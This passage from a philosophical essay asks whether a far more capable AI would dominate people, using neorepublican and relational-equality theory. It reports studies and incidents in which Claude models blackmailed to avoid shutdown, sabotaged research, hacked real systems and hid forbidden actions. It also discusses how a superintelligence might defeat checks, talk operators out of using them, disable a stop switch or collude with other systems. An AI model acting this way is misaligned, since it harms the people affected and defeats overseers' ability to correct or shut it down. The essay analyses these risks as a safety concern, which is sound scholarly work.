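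Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents. He accepts that a being that lacked a great many desires, and not just one, might not be an agent. Still, people who believe in a perfectly good God usually think of him as an agent, though he cannot want anything immoral or irrational. The idle system would lack every desire to block someone's choice, which rules out a lot. But it could still want to prove theorems, study beetles or dismantle moons, and choose between them, which seems to be enough for agency.

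Neorepublicans think that only agents can dominate, so if the system were not an agent, it would dominate nobody. Sparrow's doubt about its agency therefore would not show that people were unfree. His argument depends on the system being an agent that could interfere if it wanted to.

According to Simpson, Pettit accepts that a constraint in an agent's own mind can prevent domination if it makes the agent unable to act, as a phobia does. A man who is terrified of heights cannot climb to his neighbour's window even if he wants to. But someone who could never want to torture a child would still be able to do it if he somehow came to want to. By this standard, a system that froze whenever it tried to interfere with people would not dominate them, but one that was too good ever to try would. It is strange that people should be freer with the first system.

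Pettit distrusts good character because a person who believes interference is wrong may still interfere out of weakness or malice. That is true of human beings, but the second system cannot be weak or malicious in that way, so his reason does not apply to it either. The system still meets Pettit's definition of a dominator, because it could interfere if it wanted to. But if it truly cannot want to, it is hard to see in what sense people need its permission, so Sparrow's argument is weak against such a system.

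The case for counting an unused power becomes much stronger if there is any real chance that the system's character could fail. Sparrow doubts that anyone could make a superintelligence unable to act against people's interests. He adds that fixing its motives permanently could be dangerous, because its idea of people's interests might differ from their own. A system built in 1850 that could never act against a married woman's interests might still be preventing her from owning property in order to protect her.

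### Whether trained character is reliable

AI developers already try to give their systems a good character. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to do this with its Claude models. In earlier tests, AI models had sometimes behaved badly when they faced invented dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, several kinds of further training, then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that gave it a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

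| Further training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | About 3% |
| The same method with 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour had much less effect than examples that also gave good reasons for it. The advice data was the most striking case because it was so unlike the tests, in which the model itself faced a temptation and could act on it. In the training data, the model only advised someone else who faced a difficult decision. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

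A good score could still be misleading. Training on situations like those in the tests improved the model's scores on them but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The advice data did better in the broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In smaller models, the benefits of similar training on documents survived a further round of training by trial and error.

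In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on which character it was playing, which is especially hard to reconcile with the idea of a fixed character.

Opus 4.5 did not misbehave in the original tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say this does not guarantee that it is safe in every situation. Even 1,000 independent trials without a failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. This assumes that the trials resemble the situations the system will meet. No test of the idle system could safely reproduce the situation that matters, in which it really can block any human choice.

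Later models have given more reason for caution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The company had switched off their safeguards against hacking for the tests, and a set-up mistake gave them internet access. Anthropic blamed its own security practices, the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for a narrow task. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes it harder to tell from a model's words why it behaved well. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

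All this evidence is about *h*, the chance that a system turns hostile. It matters directly to anyone who agrees with Carter and Kramer. On their view, a fall from 22% to 1% would make people considerably freer if it carried over to the real world, but not if it held only in the tests. It also matters to Simpson, who thinks freedom has to rest on the virtue of those who could interfere. Kolodny says in a 2014 paper, which Lovett and Pettit quote, that there is no hierarchy if the powerful are "resolutely disposed to refrain" from using their power, and a system whose character changes with a name does not have a very resolute disposition.

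The evidence hardly affects Pettit's view of the idle system. Better training would give people less to fear, but even a perfect record would leave *s* at zero. The system would still dominate people until something other than its own character could stop it.

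## Whether an AI system can be anyone's superior

On Kolodny's view, the idle system is not the kind of thing that can be anyone's superior, however it is disposed to behave. The same would be true of an AI system that constantly gave orders and punished people who ignored them. Pettit sets no such limit on what can dominate, so the two philosophers would still disagree about AI systems even if they settled their dispute about unused power.

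### Kolodny's restriction to natural individuals

Kolodny (2022), in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*, describes the claim against inferiority as a claim against standing beneath "another natural individual". Icardi takes his later book to exclude "artificial, collective or natural entities" and leave only natural persons, the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies and other bodies that the law treats as persons. Kolodny repeats the restriction in his 2025 replies, in response to a critic who finds his view too individualistic. He says that even if a group could have claims of its own, only natural individuals could have claims against inferiority, because only they can be inferior or superior to each other. He calls this "plausible in itself" and gives no further argument there. Even if a bank has no complaint about ranking below another bank, as seems plausible, a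 human being might still have a complaint about ranking below a machine.

Kolodny's book does offer a reason. Pettit quotes him as saying that it would be "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person beneath a collective body. One explanation is that collectives consist of people. A woman who resents the town council's power can compare herself with each councillor, and after that there may be no further way in which the council itself could be her superior. This explanation does not apply to a single AI agent with power over her, because it has no members for her to compare herself with instead.

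Kolodny may mean that ranking needs a common scale, and that companies are not on the scale people use to rank one another. But a company can have both power and authority over people, so a place on that scale must require something more. If it requires being a single party whom others can face, talk to and bargain with, an AI agent is a better candidate than a company.

Pettit also quotes Kolodny's suggestion that people's distaste for subordination is a legacy of the pecking order in other social animals. Hens rank themselves against other hens, not the farmer, so perhaps people's concern with rank is only about other people. But the origin of a reaction doesn't settle where it is appropriate. For example, fear of heights makes sense on an unfenced roof, even though the fear is much older than buildings.

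The word "natural" raises a separate problem. Suppose a creature from another planet took charge of a town and made everyone kneel to it each morning. If it counts as a natural individual because it evolved, the townspeople are its inferiors, but they would not be the inferiors of an AI system that did the same, even though the two rulers would differ only in how they came to exist. If "natural" means human, the townspeople have no complaint about their rank under the alien either, which is hard to believe.

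A better defence of the restriction starts from Kolodny's remark that the state is made up of other people. Part of the complaint against a master is that he is no better than the people he orders about. That complaint applies only to a moral equal, so if an AI system is not one, being in its power might be a misfortune, like being caught in a winter storm, and not an insult. This seems right for a system that merely gets in people's way, but less so for one that demands deference, since having to kneel to a statue could be more insulting than having to kneel to a king.

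Animals are a useful comparison because they can be natural individuals without being human. Justice Everywhere's *Relational equality and the status of animals* notes that people have revered some animals as gods. Villagers who must step aside for a sacred cow seem to rank below the priests who enforce the rule, rather than below the cow, because the cow does not know the rule exists. The article also says that animals are hard to include in relational equality because they cannot treat people as equals in return. Neither point applies to a vastly capable AI system, which could enforce such a rule itself and could treat people as equals or refuse to.

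Kolodny's restriction suits the companies and states he had in mind well, but he has not shown that it covers a machine that acts alone.

### Which AI systems Pettit would count as agents

Pettit holds that only agents can dominate. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve some goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. The system need not always succeed, and his definition includes no requirement for a body, feelings or consciousness.

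He then distinguishes two kinds of agent by where their plans come from. A plan-making agent works out what to do in an open range of situations. His example is a local council that tries to reduce dangers to the public in whatever way seems best, whether on the roads, in schools or at the beach. A plan-taking agent has a ready plan for each of a limited number of situations and only has to recognise which one has arisen. The lifeguards the council hires are plan-taking agents, with one drill for a swimmer with cramp and another for a swimmer caught in a current. Pettit thinks both kinds can dominate. The lifeguards would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

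Many current AI agents make plans. When given a bug report, a coding agent searches for the cause, tries a fix, and tries something else if the tests fail. Pettit requires only that an agent be generally reliable in pursuing some goal, and a system that is poor at designing experiments may be very reliable at another task, such as deleting files. Epoch's disappointing trials of office work therefore need not count against calling such systems agents.

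Simple machines are harder cases for the definition. A ticket barrier at a railway station responds differently to valid and invalid tickets, so it looks like a crude plan-taking agent. Yet it would be absurd to say the barrier dominates the passengers. The railway company might dominate them, if it could shut them out as it pleased. Pettit can exclude the barrier because he requires a dominator to know about its power, and the barrier has no representation of what it could do to anyone.

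That condition, however, has odd results for current AI agents. Suppose a hospital gives an agent the technical means to cancel any patient's operation. The agent starts each morning with no memory of the day before, and it receives a list of its permissions only on some mornings. If knowledge requires having that list, the agent could dominate the patients on Tuesday and not on Wednesday, even though their protection hasn't changed. Pettit might reply that the agent knows its permissions as long as it can look them up, just as a man knows a telephone number written in his notebook. That is more sensible, but it makes the condition very easy for a capable system to meet. Whether the agent dominates the patients would then depend on whether the hospital's staff could overrule it in time.

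### Dung's five dimensions of agency

Pettit's definition helps decide whether something is an agent at all. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung instead rates systems on five dimensions, so one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others. He requires any agent to be at least minimally goal-directed, but treats the other dimensions as independent of one another. The language models he used as examples were chatbots that could only produce text. The last column below applies his tests to an agent that can use a computer.

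| Dimension | What it involves | Text-only chatbot | Agent that can use a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many different situations | Minimal | Clear |
| Autonomy | Acting without a prompt, and learning from the environment | Lacking | Partial, since a person usually sets the task |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | Lacking | High online, unless a person must approve each step |
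| Planning | Taking steps now because they will help later | Limited | Substantial |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on one's reasons | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Efficacy is the dimension most closely connected with power-over. Dung says people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, are agents who lack efficacy. The AI system in the sealed building would similarly lack efficacy, however highly it scored on the other dimensions.

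Domination requires more than efficacy and a goal. According to Dung, even bacteria have a little goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy. A bacterial epidemic can close every school in a country, but that doesn't mean that children normally attend with the bacteria's permission. To give permission, a party must presumably be able to recognize what someone wants to do and decide whether to allow it. That requires at least the ability to plan, which current AI agents seem to have, and perhaps the ability to act for reasons. Whether they can act for reasons depends partly on how much reflection this takes. Dung suggests that an agent might have to represent its reasons as reasons and be able to approve or reject them.

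None of the five dimensions presupposes consciousness, although Dung leaves open whether some forms of agency require it. Whether a system is conscious matters more to Kolodny's account of hierarchy than to Pettit's account of domination. A system without consciousness could still stop people from travelling, but it is less clear that it could welcome its position over them and so meet Kolodny's endorsement condition.

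### Whether the people behind the system are the real superiors

Unlike the three imagined systems, real AI systems have owners, and it may be the owners who stand above everybody else. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) calls people's relationships with AI systems "layered", because a company stands behind the system and shapes what it does. The paper mentions the companion app Replika, whose users found that their companions behaved differently after the company updated the software. A user who resented the change would have little reason to blame the companion. The paper adds that AI systems can hide who is in control. A provider may keep more influence than it admits, while the people operating the system get more than their share of the blame when it fails.

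If most people shopped, banked and read the news through one company's AI agents, the company could hide a cheaper shop or misreport what a candidate had said. Both would be interference in Pettit's sense, and if no law or rival prevented such interference, the company would dominate its customers. Kolodny could add that the company's directors were the customers' superiors. The agents' abilities would matter a great deal, but as a means for some people to gain power over others.

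Maas (2025), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, uses Pettit's theory to conclude instead that AI systems dominate every citizen of a digital society. She argues that people in these societies increasingly depend on AI systems for their basic liberties, the ones they need to function as equals, and that nobody can hold the systems to account because regulation is ineffective. She traces this domination to an "innovation-friendly" approach that social and economic structures make possible.

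Maas has in mind systems that seem fairly innocent, and probably not all of them are agents. Suppose a program gives each applicant for housing benefit a score, and an office refuses anyone who scores below 40. The program has no goal of keeping people out of their homes. If nobody can challenge the refusals, the applicants are in a bad position, but it seems to be the office that dominates them. Saying that the program dominates them could even help the office avoid responsibility. The case would be different if the program could investigate applicants, decide what to ask them and change its approach when they objected. Maas's explanation of the cause also suggests that many of these systems are unchecked only because governments have chosen not to check them.

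The appeal to owners becomes much weaker when nobody controls the system. Its designers may be to blame for releasing it, but that does not give them power over others. A man who lets a tiger loose in a market is responsible for the injuries, but he does not become the town's master, and he is in danger too. Other people might benefit from the system, for example if it happened to supply their region first, and could then have more comparative power than their neighbours. That would be a real inequality between people, but it would not explain what was wrong with everyone's relation to the system.

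Suppose a company runs a country's water supply through an AI system, and its board can order the system to cut off any household. One night the system locks the board out and then carries on exactly as before. If only people can be superiors, the lockout leaves the customers with no superiors, and the board members are now in the same position as them. This implies that the customers' standing has improved, which is odd because they are no safer and no longer have anyone to sue.

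Kolodny could accept this result. People whose cruel king drowns in a flood also lose a superior, even if the flood harms them more than he did, and they still have claims to protection from it. This reply is more convincing if the water system is like the flood than if it is like the king. Unlike a flood, the system could bargain with people and could change what it does to punish a village for complaining. If it is an agent in Pettit's sense and knows what it could do to people, it is more like the king.

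### Whether greater ability earns higher moral standing

Regard raises a separate problem. If AI systems deserved more moral consideration than people, treating their interests as more important would be merited, and Kolodny would not object. In *Superhuman Moral Standing* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether any being could deserve such priority over humans, as most people think a human life deserves priority over a frog's. He describes three ways a being might deserve it.

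An AI system might have much more of whatever gives people their moral standing. Some philosophers say that standing comes from the capacity for pleasure and pain, others from the capacity for rational thought, and others from the ability to flourish in friendship, work and play. A system that could feel a thousand times as much joy as a person, or reason far better than anyone, might seem to count for more. But Schwitzgebel points out that people do not apply this reasoning to one another. A moody man who feels everything intensely does not deserve more consideration than his placid brother, nor does a more rational person deserve more than a less rational one. Perhaps everyone above some threshold has full moral standing, however far above it they are, in which case a superhuman system would be people's equal.

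Schwitzgebel thinks there are still ways around the threshold. The being might have so much more of the relevant capacity that it differs in kind. Or it might have formally equal standing but deserve more weight in practice, as when utilitarians count the interests of people and mice equally but usually favour people because their experiences are richer.

A being might also have some capacity that people cannot imagine, just as a sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency. People who think only one thing matters morally, such as pleasure, can reject this possibility. Those who think several things matter have less reason to be sure that humans have all of them.

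Finally, AI systems might be hard to count. If a system can split into a hundred copies and merge again, it is unclear whether its interests should have the weight of one person's, a hundred people's or something in between. This also complicates any theory of social rank, including Kolodny's. He has to identify one party as higher and another as lower, and there may be no settled answer to how many parties such a system contains.

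An ability gap alone gives little support to any of these possibilities. A system that can out-think everyone may still feel nothing, and if pleasure and pain are what matter, a system without feelings would have no standing. Great ability is better evidence of rational capacity, but the threshold is a serious obstacle there. We cannot rule out an unknown capacity, but that possibility gives nobody a reason to defer to a particular system now.

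One being can have higher moral standing than another without having higher social rank. Most people think a human being matters more than a frog, but a frog in a remote pond is not subordinate to anyone. Likewise, if a distant AI system deserved to be rescued before a human being, people on Earth would have to accept an unwelcome fact about ethics, but the system would not be their superior.

### Authority without moral responsibility

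Earp and colleagues consider whether an AI system could properly fill a superior role, such as a teacher's or a supervisor's. They emphasise that hierarchy in this sense depends on unequal authority, not just unequal power or knowledge. If authority requires the capacity for moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack, a system can only act as though it has authority. It would be like a small girl giving orders to her older siblings, who may play along but have no duty to obey.

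Earp and colleagues think people might treat AI systems as having authority, though they do not try to settle whether the systems could really have it. If an AI teacher explained things well, noticed when pupils were confused and set good homework, pupils and parents might come to feel bound by its instructions. It would then have informal authority based on its perceived competence.

Informal authority is enough for Kolodny, whether or not people ought to obey it. If the girl's brothers and sisters did whatever she told them, year after year, she would have authority over them in his sense. An AI system's lack of moral responsibility therefore cannot by itself prevent it from having the sort of authority that makes up a hierarchy, so how people actually behave towards AI systems matters a great deal.

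### Experiments on deference to AI

Participants in a survey by Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues thought a human should have at least as much authority as a superintelligent AI in nearly all the relationships they considered, even when the human was a student and the AI was the teacher. For the survey, reported in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, the researchers asked 432 adults in the United States to imagine the world ten years ahead and judge seven kinds of relationship, including those between teachers and students and between supervisors and assistants. Some participants judged relationships between two people, and others judged the same relationships between a person and a superintelligent AI.

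People are more obedient in the laboratory than these answers suggest. *Obedience to robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) adapted Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks. One group took instructions from a human experimenter and the other from a humanoid robot. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when robot tells them*, two people in each group refused to continue, all of them late in the experiment.

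Human and robot supervisors had different effects in an experiment with a duller task. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* describes how participants changed file extensions while either a person or a robot called Pepper supervised them. If a participant stopped for more than ten seconds, the supervisor urged them to carry on.

| | Human supervisor | Robot supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Level of obedience | 75% | 63% |
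| Average time per file | 23 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Average number of files changed | 355 | 224 |

The participants knew they were in a university laboratory and may have thought they were obeying the scientists who had put the robot there, so it is uncertain how much they were obeying the robot itself. Neither experiment used a robot more capable than people, so neither shows how a vast gap in ability would affect obedience.

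Studies of advice come closer to measuring the effect of ability. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is often wrong. Participants could consult an AI chatbot, and the researchers secretly varied whether it gave correct answers. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people got about 46% right without the chatbot, 71% when it was correct, and about 31% when it was wrong. In the first experiment, participants who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it misled them. Shaw and Nave found that payment for correct answers and immediate feedback did not remove the effect.

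Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", but it need not involve treating the chatbot as a superior. A driver who follows a faulty navigation system into a dead end relies on it too much without thinking it outranks her. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes a related effect, which occurs even when the advice is wrong and people are rewarded for accuracy. It offers three possible explanations. People may trust the AI, they may find it easier to commit to an answer once one is available, or fluent wording may stop them from noticing their doubt. Only the first depends much on how highly people regard the system.

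In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral judgements, AI advice with reasons influenced people about as much as pressure from other people did, while unexplained advice had less effect. This looks more like persuasion than submission, since someone who simply deferred to the AI as a superior would not need reasons. But if a system could always produce persuasive reasons, people might follow it as often as they would a superior.

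Studies of people's attitudes give even less support to the idea that they look up to capable machines. Schenk, Müller and Keiser asked 578 people to judge how acceptable it was for different agents to do tasks such as diagnosing cancer. Participants found using AI less acceptable than using human staff, and the status of the organisation using the AI affected their judgement. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes experiments in which an emotional, dancing robot with roughly human abilities made participants see other people as less human, but a robot with abilities far beyond human ones made them see people as more human. The wide gap seems to have made participants treat the robot as a different sort of thing rather than a better version of themselves.

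AI systems can still affect how people rank relative to one another. Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024) found that people attribute less status to a worker whose manager is an algorithm. The effect persisted when the researchers used GPT-3, an early language model, to build a manager that gave instructions, feedback and payments. A worker with an algorithm for a boss might therefore rank below a colleague with a human boss, even if neither ranked below the algorithm.

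## Whether people can keep control or a way out

A worker who ranks below his colleagues because an algorithm manages him can usually look for another job. Kolodny thinks that an easy way out makes unequal power less objectionable, or even unobjectionable, and that limiting the power and controlling its holder can do the same. People might therefore accept the idle system or the provider if they could leave it or keep it in check, but it is doubtful that they could do either when the other party can out-think everyone.

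### Kolodny's tempering factors

Wilson mentions several tempering factors that apply to relations of any kind. Power can be episodic, like a pilot's power over passengers during a single flight. It can be escapable, like a landlord's power over a tenant who could easily rent elsewhere. It can be limited in content, as when a librarian can fine a reader but has no say over where she lives. The two parties can also deal with each other as equals in some other recognised way, as when a manager and her assistant sit on the same jury.

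Kolodny concedes Pettit's point that these factors are mostly missing from people's relation to the state. The state is permanent and reaches into most of life, and hardly anyone can live outside one. Kolodny therefore adds conditions for institutions. Officials should use their power only for impersonal reasons, their decisions should bind them too, and they should answer to citizens. "Least discretion" means that officials have no more freedom of judgement than the purpose of their office requires. "Equal influence" means that everyone under a power has an equal opportunity to affect how officials use it.

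He also requires popular control of the highest officials, which takes three forms. Occupancy control is the ability to decide who holds office. Regulative control is the ability to constrain or overrule officials' decisions. Directive control is the ability to give officials instructions that they follow.

| Tempering factor | Idle system | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | No, its power never lapses | No, people need its supplies every day |
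| Escapable | No | Only through some very bad years |
| Limited in content | No, it could block any choice | Partly, since it can only withhold supplies |
| Egalitarian relationship | None, as it has no dealings with people | None |
| Least discretion | No | Only if rules fix who gets what |
| Equal influence | Everyone has the same influence, which is none | The same |
| Popular control | None | None |

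Equal influence is a weak condition because an AI despot could satisfy it by responding to no one. Kolodny, quoted by Pettit, supports the condition by arguing that if I have as much influence over a decision as anyone else, "there's no one to whom I can point" as my superior. Under that AI, no human would have more influence than any other. The condition would therefore be met unless the AI counted as one of the individuals whose influence is compared, and Kolodny thinks only natural individuals can be superiors. Popular control would exclude such a despot.

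Pettit also asks whether officials must be forced to meet these conditions or may choose to. He thinks Kolodny's remarks suggest that choosing is enough, since Kolodny says equal influence can rest on people's disposition to respect it. If so, the provider could temper its own power by promising to obey a popular vote. But it could break the promise the next day, and a neorepublican would say that people controlled the provider only with its permission.

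Leaving the provider is harder than the table suggests. Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century writer, argued that a despot's subjects could end his rule simply by ceasing to support him. Pettit thinks this is a fallacy, because each subject pays taxes and obeys expecting the others to, and they have no plan for stopping together. Similarly, a household that wants to leave the provider cannot reopen a power station by itself. People have a way out only if they have agreed in advance who will run the farms and power stations, and have kept enough of them in working order.

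### Whether a more capable system could defeat any check

Sparrow accepted other writers' claim that no human check would hold against a superintelligence. The argument is that people can guard only against the tricks they can think of, and a system that out-thinks everyone will think of others. As the gap in ability widens, every check becomes less reliable, until all are worthless.

A vast gap in ability would not necessarily subordinate humans to AI systems. A world chess champion with only a king left cannot beat a beginner who still has a queen, because there are no winning moves for her to find. Similarly, an AI system could not escape from a sealed building that really had no way out. However, chess has fixed rules that both players know. People who design controls on an AI system could be wrong about what is possible, and the system would need to find only one of their mistakes.

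A check also depends on the people who operate it, who must notice that something is wrong and decide to act. A very capable system might leave the check intact and convince them not to use it. Some of the reasons it gives might even be true, which would make it harder for them to know when to disregard what it says.

### Whether people could tell it what to do

Control could fail even if the system were perfectly obedient. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer assumes that engineers can make a superintelligence do what people want, as people themselves understand it. He doubts this would be enough, because the system would have options no human had ever imagined. He is human too and can't describe those options directly, so he writes imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants.

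In one memoir, the humans build bridges for a colony and spear anteaters. They do only what the ants can understand, so they never study disease and don't know what to do when an infection destroys the colonies. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters and are free to pursue it. They breed anteaters on enormous farms, then release them beside the ant hills to spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before anyone kills it. The ants could not have forbidden this in advance, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm.

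Tighter rules prevent such disasters but also much of the good the humans could do. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain a fungus. If they may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but cannot develop an antifungal drug. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, because ants that understood physics would be very different from ants.

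The memoirs illustrate limits to all three forms of popular control. The ants have directive control over tasks like building bridges, but their instructions cover very little of what humans can do. They can't use regulative control against the anteater farms because they don't know there is anything to overrule. They might still be able to dismiss the humans, a crude form of occupancy control, but they would have no good way of telling when to do it. Least discretion also becomes less of a restraint, because if the purpose of the humans' office is to keep ants alive, that purpose justifies giving the humans more freedom of judgement the more they know.

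Conitzer accepts that people might settle for a system that does only what they can understand. That would be a reasonable choice for someone whose main concern is subordination, because it leaves people in charge, though they may have to go without cures they badly want. The restriction would be hard to keep during an epidemic, when the system could save millions of lives by doing something nobody understood.

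Conitzer also describes smaller gaps. In one, a system understands each subject only about as well as a talented person could after a lifetime of study, and people could still contribute usefully to its decisions, given enough effort and help. He sees little reason to expect progress to stop there. After a century, he notes, physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics, which may mean that human understanding is already near its limits in some areas. He finds it more realistic that a system might be vastly better than people in some respects and worse in others. This is closer to the models of late 2026, which can settle famous problems in mathematics but still plan experiments poorly.

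### Allies among AI systems, and things people run

People might use some AI systems to check others, just as a patient who cannot judge her surgeon's work can ask another surgeon. Bales suggests that if no single system had a decisive advantage, people could ally with some systems against the rest. Systems that people controlled would narrow the gap in ability even if they were less sophisticated than the system they opposed. He adds that systems that cared about human flourishing might build institutions to limit what other systems could do to people.

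According to Bales, whether AI systems would band together depends partly on what people could offer an alliance, and on whether the systems could cooperate better with one another than with people. A vast gap in ability makes both more worrying. An ally strong enough to protect people from a hostile system would also be strong enough to dominate them. People would be safer if several such systems restrained one another, as a small country can stay independent while its larger neighbours are rivals. But rivals can agree to cooperate, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did when they divided Poland between them in the late eighteenth century.

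People would be in a stronger position if the system depended on something they ran, such as the factories that made its spare parts. They could withhold what it needed, but its need would also give it a reason to control them, as in Bales's "Goldilocks zone". Plantation owners needed the people they enslaved, and that need did not make the owners gentler. A system that kept improving might also learn to make its own parts, so people could not rely on it needing them for long.

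The hope that trade will keep the peace between people and AI systems is hard to reconcile with the hope that people will find allies among those systems. Bales cites research on war which found that trade between two countries makes them less likely to fight each other, but that trade with many partners can make war more likely, because each country then relies less on any one partner. He suggests that trade with people might therefore do most to keep the peace if there were only one advanced AI system. But people can find allies among AI systems only if there are several.

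### A working stop switch

The earlier example measured one party's power over another by how much it could change the other's best attainable result. The same measure applies to people's power over an AI system. If people have a switch that turns the system off, and the system cannot stop them from using it, they can move its best attainable result between 1,000 and 0.

| | System's power over people | People's power over the system | What people lose by stopping it |
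|---|---|---|---|
| Idle system, no switch | 10 | 0 | They cannot stop it |
| Idle system, working switch | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Provider, working switch | 90 | 1,000 | 90 |
| Provider, working switch, after people lose skills | 96 | 1,000 | 96 |
| Provider, working switch and a good fallback | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |

The ability gap is vast in every row. A running system can attain 1,000 alone, while people without its help can attain 10 in most rows, 4 after they lose skills and 90 with a good fallback. However, each side now has power over the other. It is safer to say that each can take everything the other has than that people have a hundred times as much power as the idle system, because a unit may not matter equally to both sides.

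People could stop the idle system without losing anything, but if they stopped the provider, they would lose 90 of their 100. A provider that knew this might doubt that they would ever do it. If they had kept enough farms and power stations to reach 90 without the provider, they would lose only 10 by stopping it. A good fallback therefore protects people if the provider withdraws and makes their threat to stop it more believable.

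A switch might not work every time. If *r* is the chance that it works when the system resists, people's power over the system is 1,000 × *r* on average. That is 900 if the switch works nine times in ten, but only 10 if it works once in a hundred. The idle system as originally described could block any choice, including the choice to use a switch, so its *r* is zero. If people had a working switch, the system could no longer block every choice, but it would be just as able at everything else. The example therefore shows that people can control a system despite a vast gap in ability. Sparrow argues that *r* would not stay high as the gap widened, and the example gives no reason to think it would.

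Anyone who can switch off the provider also has power over the people who rely on it, because switching it off reduces them from 100 to 10. If one official controlled the switch, with no rules about when to use it, she would have the same power over the public as the provider has.

### Whether mutual control is freedom

In Andreas Schmidt's example of a lawless Wild West, the gunmen are in a position he calls "mutual domination". People with a stop switch for an AI system could be in much the same position. They could shut down the idle system at any time, but it could also block their choices at any time, and neither would be accountable to anyone.

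By Schmidt's reasoning, the switch would not free people from domination, because the system would still have unchecked power over them. The system would simply be dominated too. MacRae thinks domination requires unequal power, so he could say that people were no longer dominated if they and the system had about equal power over each other. Kolodny's theory also requires an inequality. A switch may therefore do more to keep people from being inferior to the system than to make them free.

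The standoff would be worse if either side could gain by acting first. In Schmidt's town, whoever shoots first almost always wins, so a nervous man has a reason to shoot before anyone threatens him. People and the system would have the same reason to strike first if the system could disable the switch before anyone reached it. If the switch would work even after an attack, neither side would gain by striking first, and the peace might last for generations. But people would still have to wonder what might provoke the system, and under Pettit's eyeball test, a good reason for fear is evidence of domination.

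The woman with the strong neighbour is safe because the police will come if he blocks her gateway, not because the two are in a standoff. The same law prevents her from having him arrested just because she dislikes him. A switch could work more like the police if its holders could use it only when the system interfered with someone. The system would then have less reason to fear people, and households that relied on the provider would have less reason to fear whoever held the switch.

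Pettit suggests a test for power under rules of this kind. Someone who dislikes a public decision, such as one to build a prison near her house, should have good reason to think it was just tough luck and did not depend on anyone's ill will. Suppose a storm leaves the provider short of electricity and a village goes without for a week. The decision passes the test if rules that the provider cannot override send power to hospitals first, because the village would have lost its supply whatever the provider thought of the villagers. If the provider decides each case as it likes, the villagers lack good reason to think it was just tough luck, even if the decision was fair.

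### Company rules on human control

AI companies already instruct their models to accept human control. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that the new version adds a principle of cooperating with human monitoring, correction and shutdown. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models also need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. This gives models more discretion as they improve, which is a mild form of Conitzer's problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

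Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. People's abilities to do these things are close to Kolodny's three forms of control. Directing a model is directive control, modifying it is one way to constrain what it does, and shutting it down is half of occupancy control, which also requires the ability to choose what replaces it. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* describes a draft code for Microsoft's models, published in September 2026, that puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development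 from 2027.

According to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*, Microsoft wants to build superintelligence that is "subordinate" and keeps people at the top of the food chain. That goal makes sense only if a vast gap in ability would not by itself put the AI in charge.

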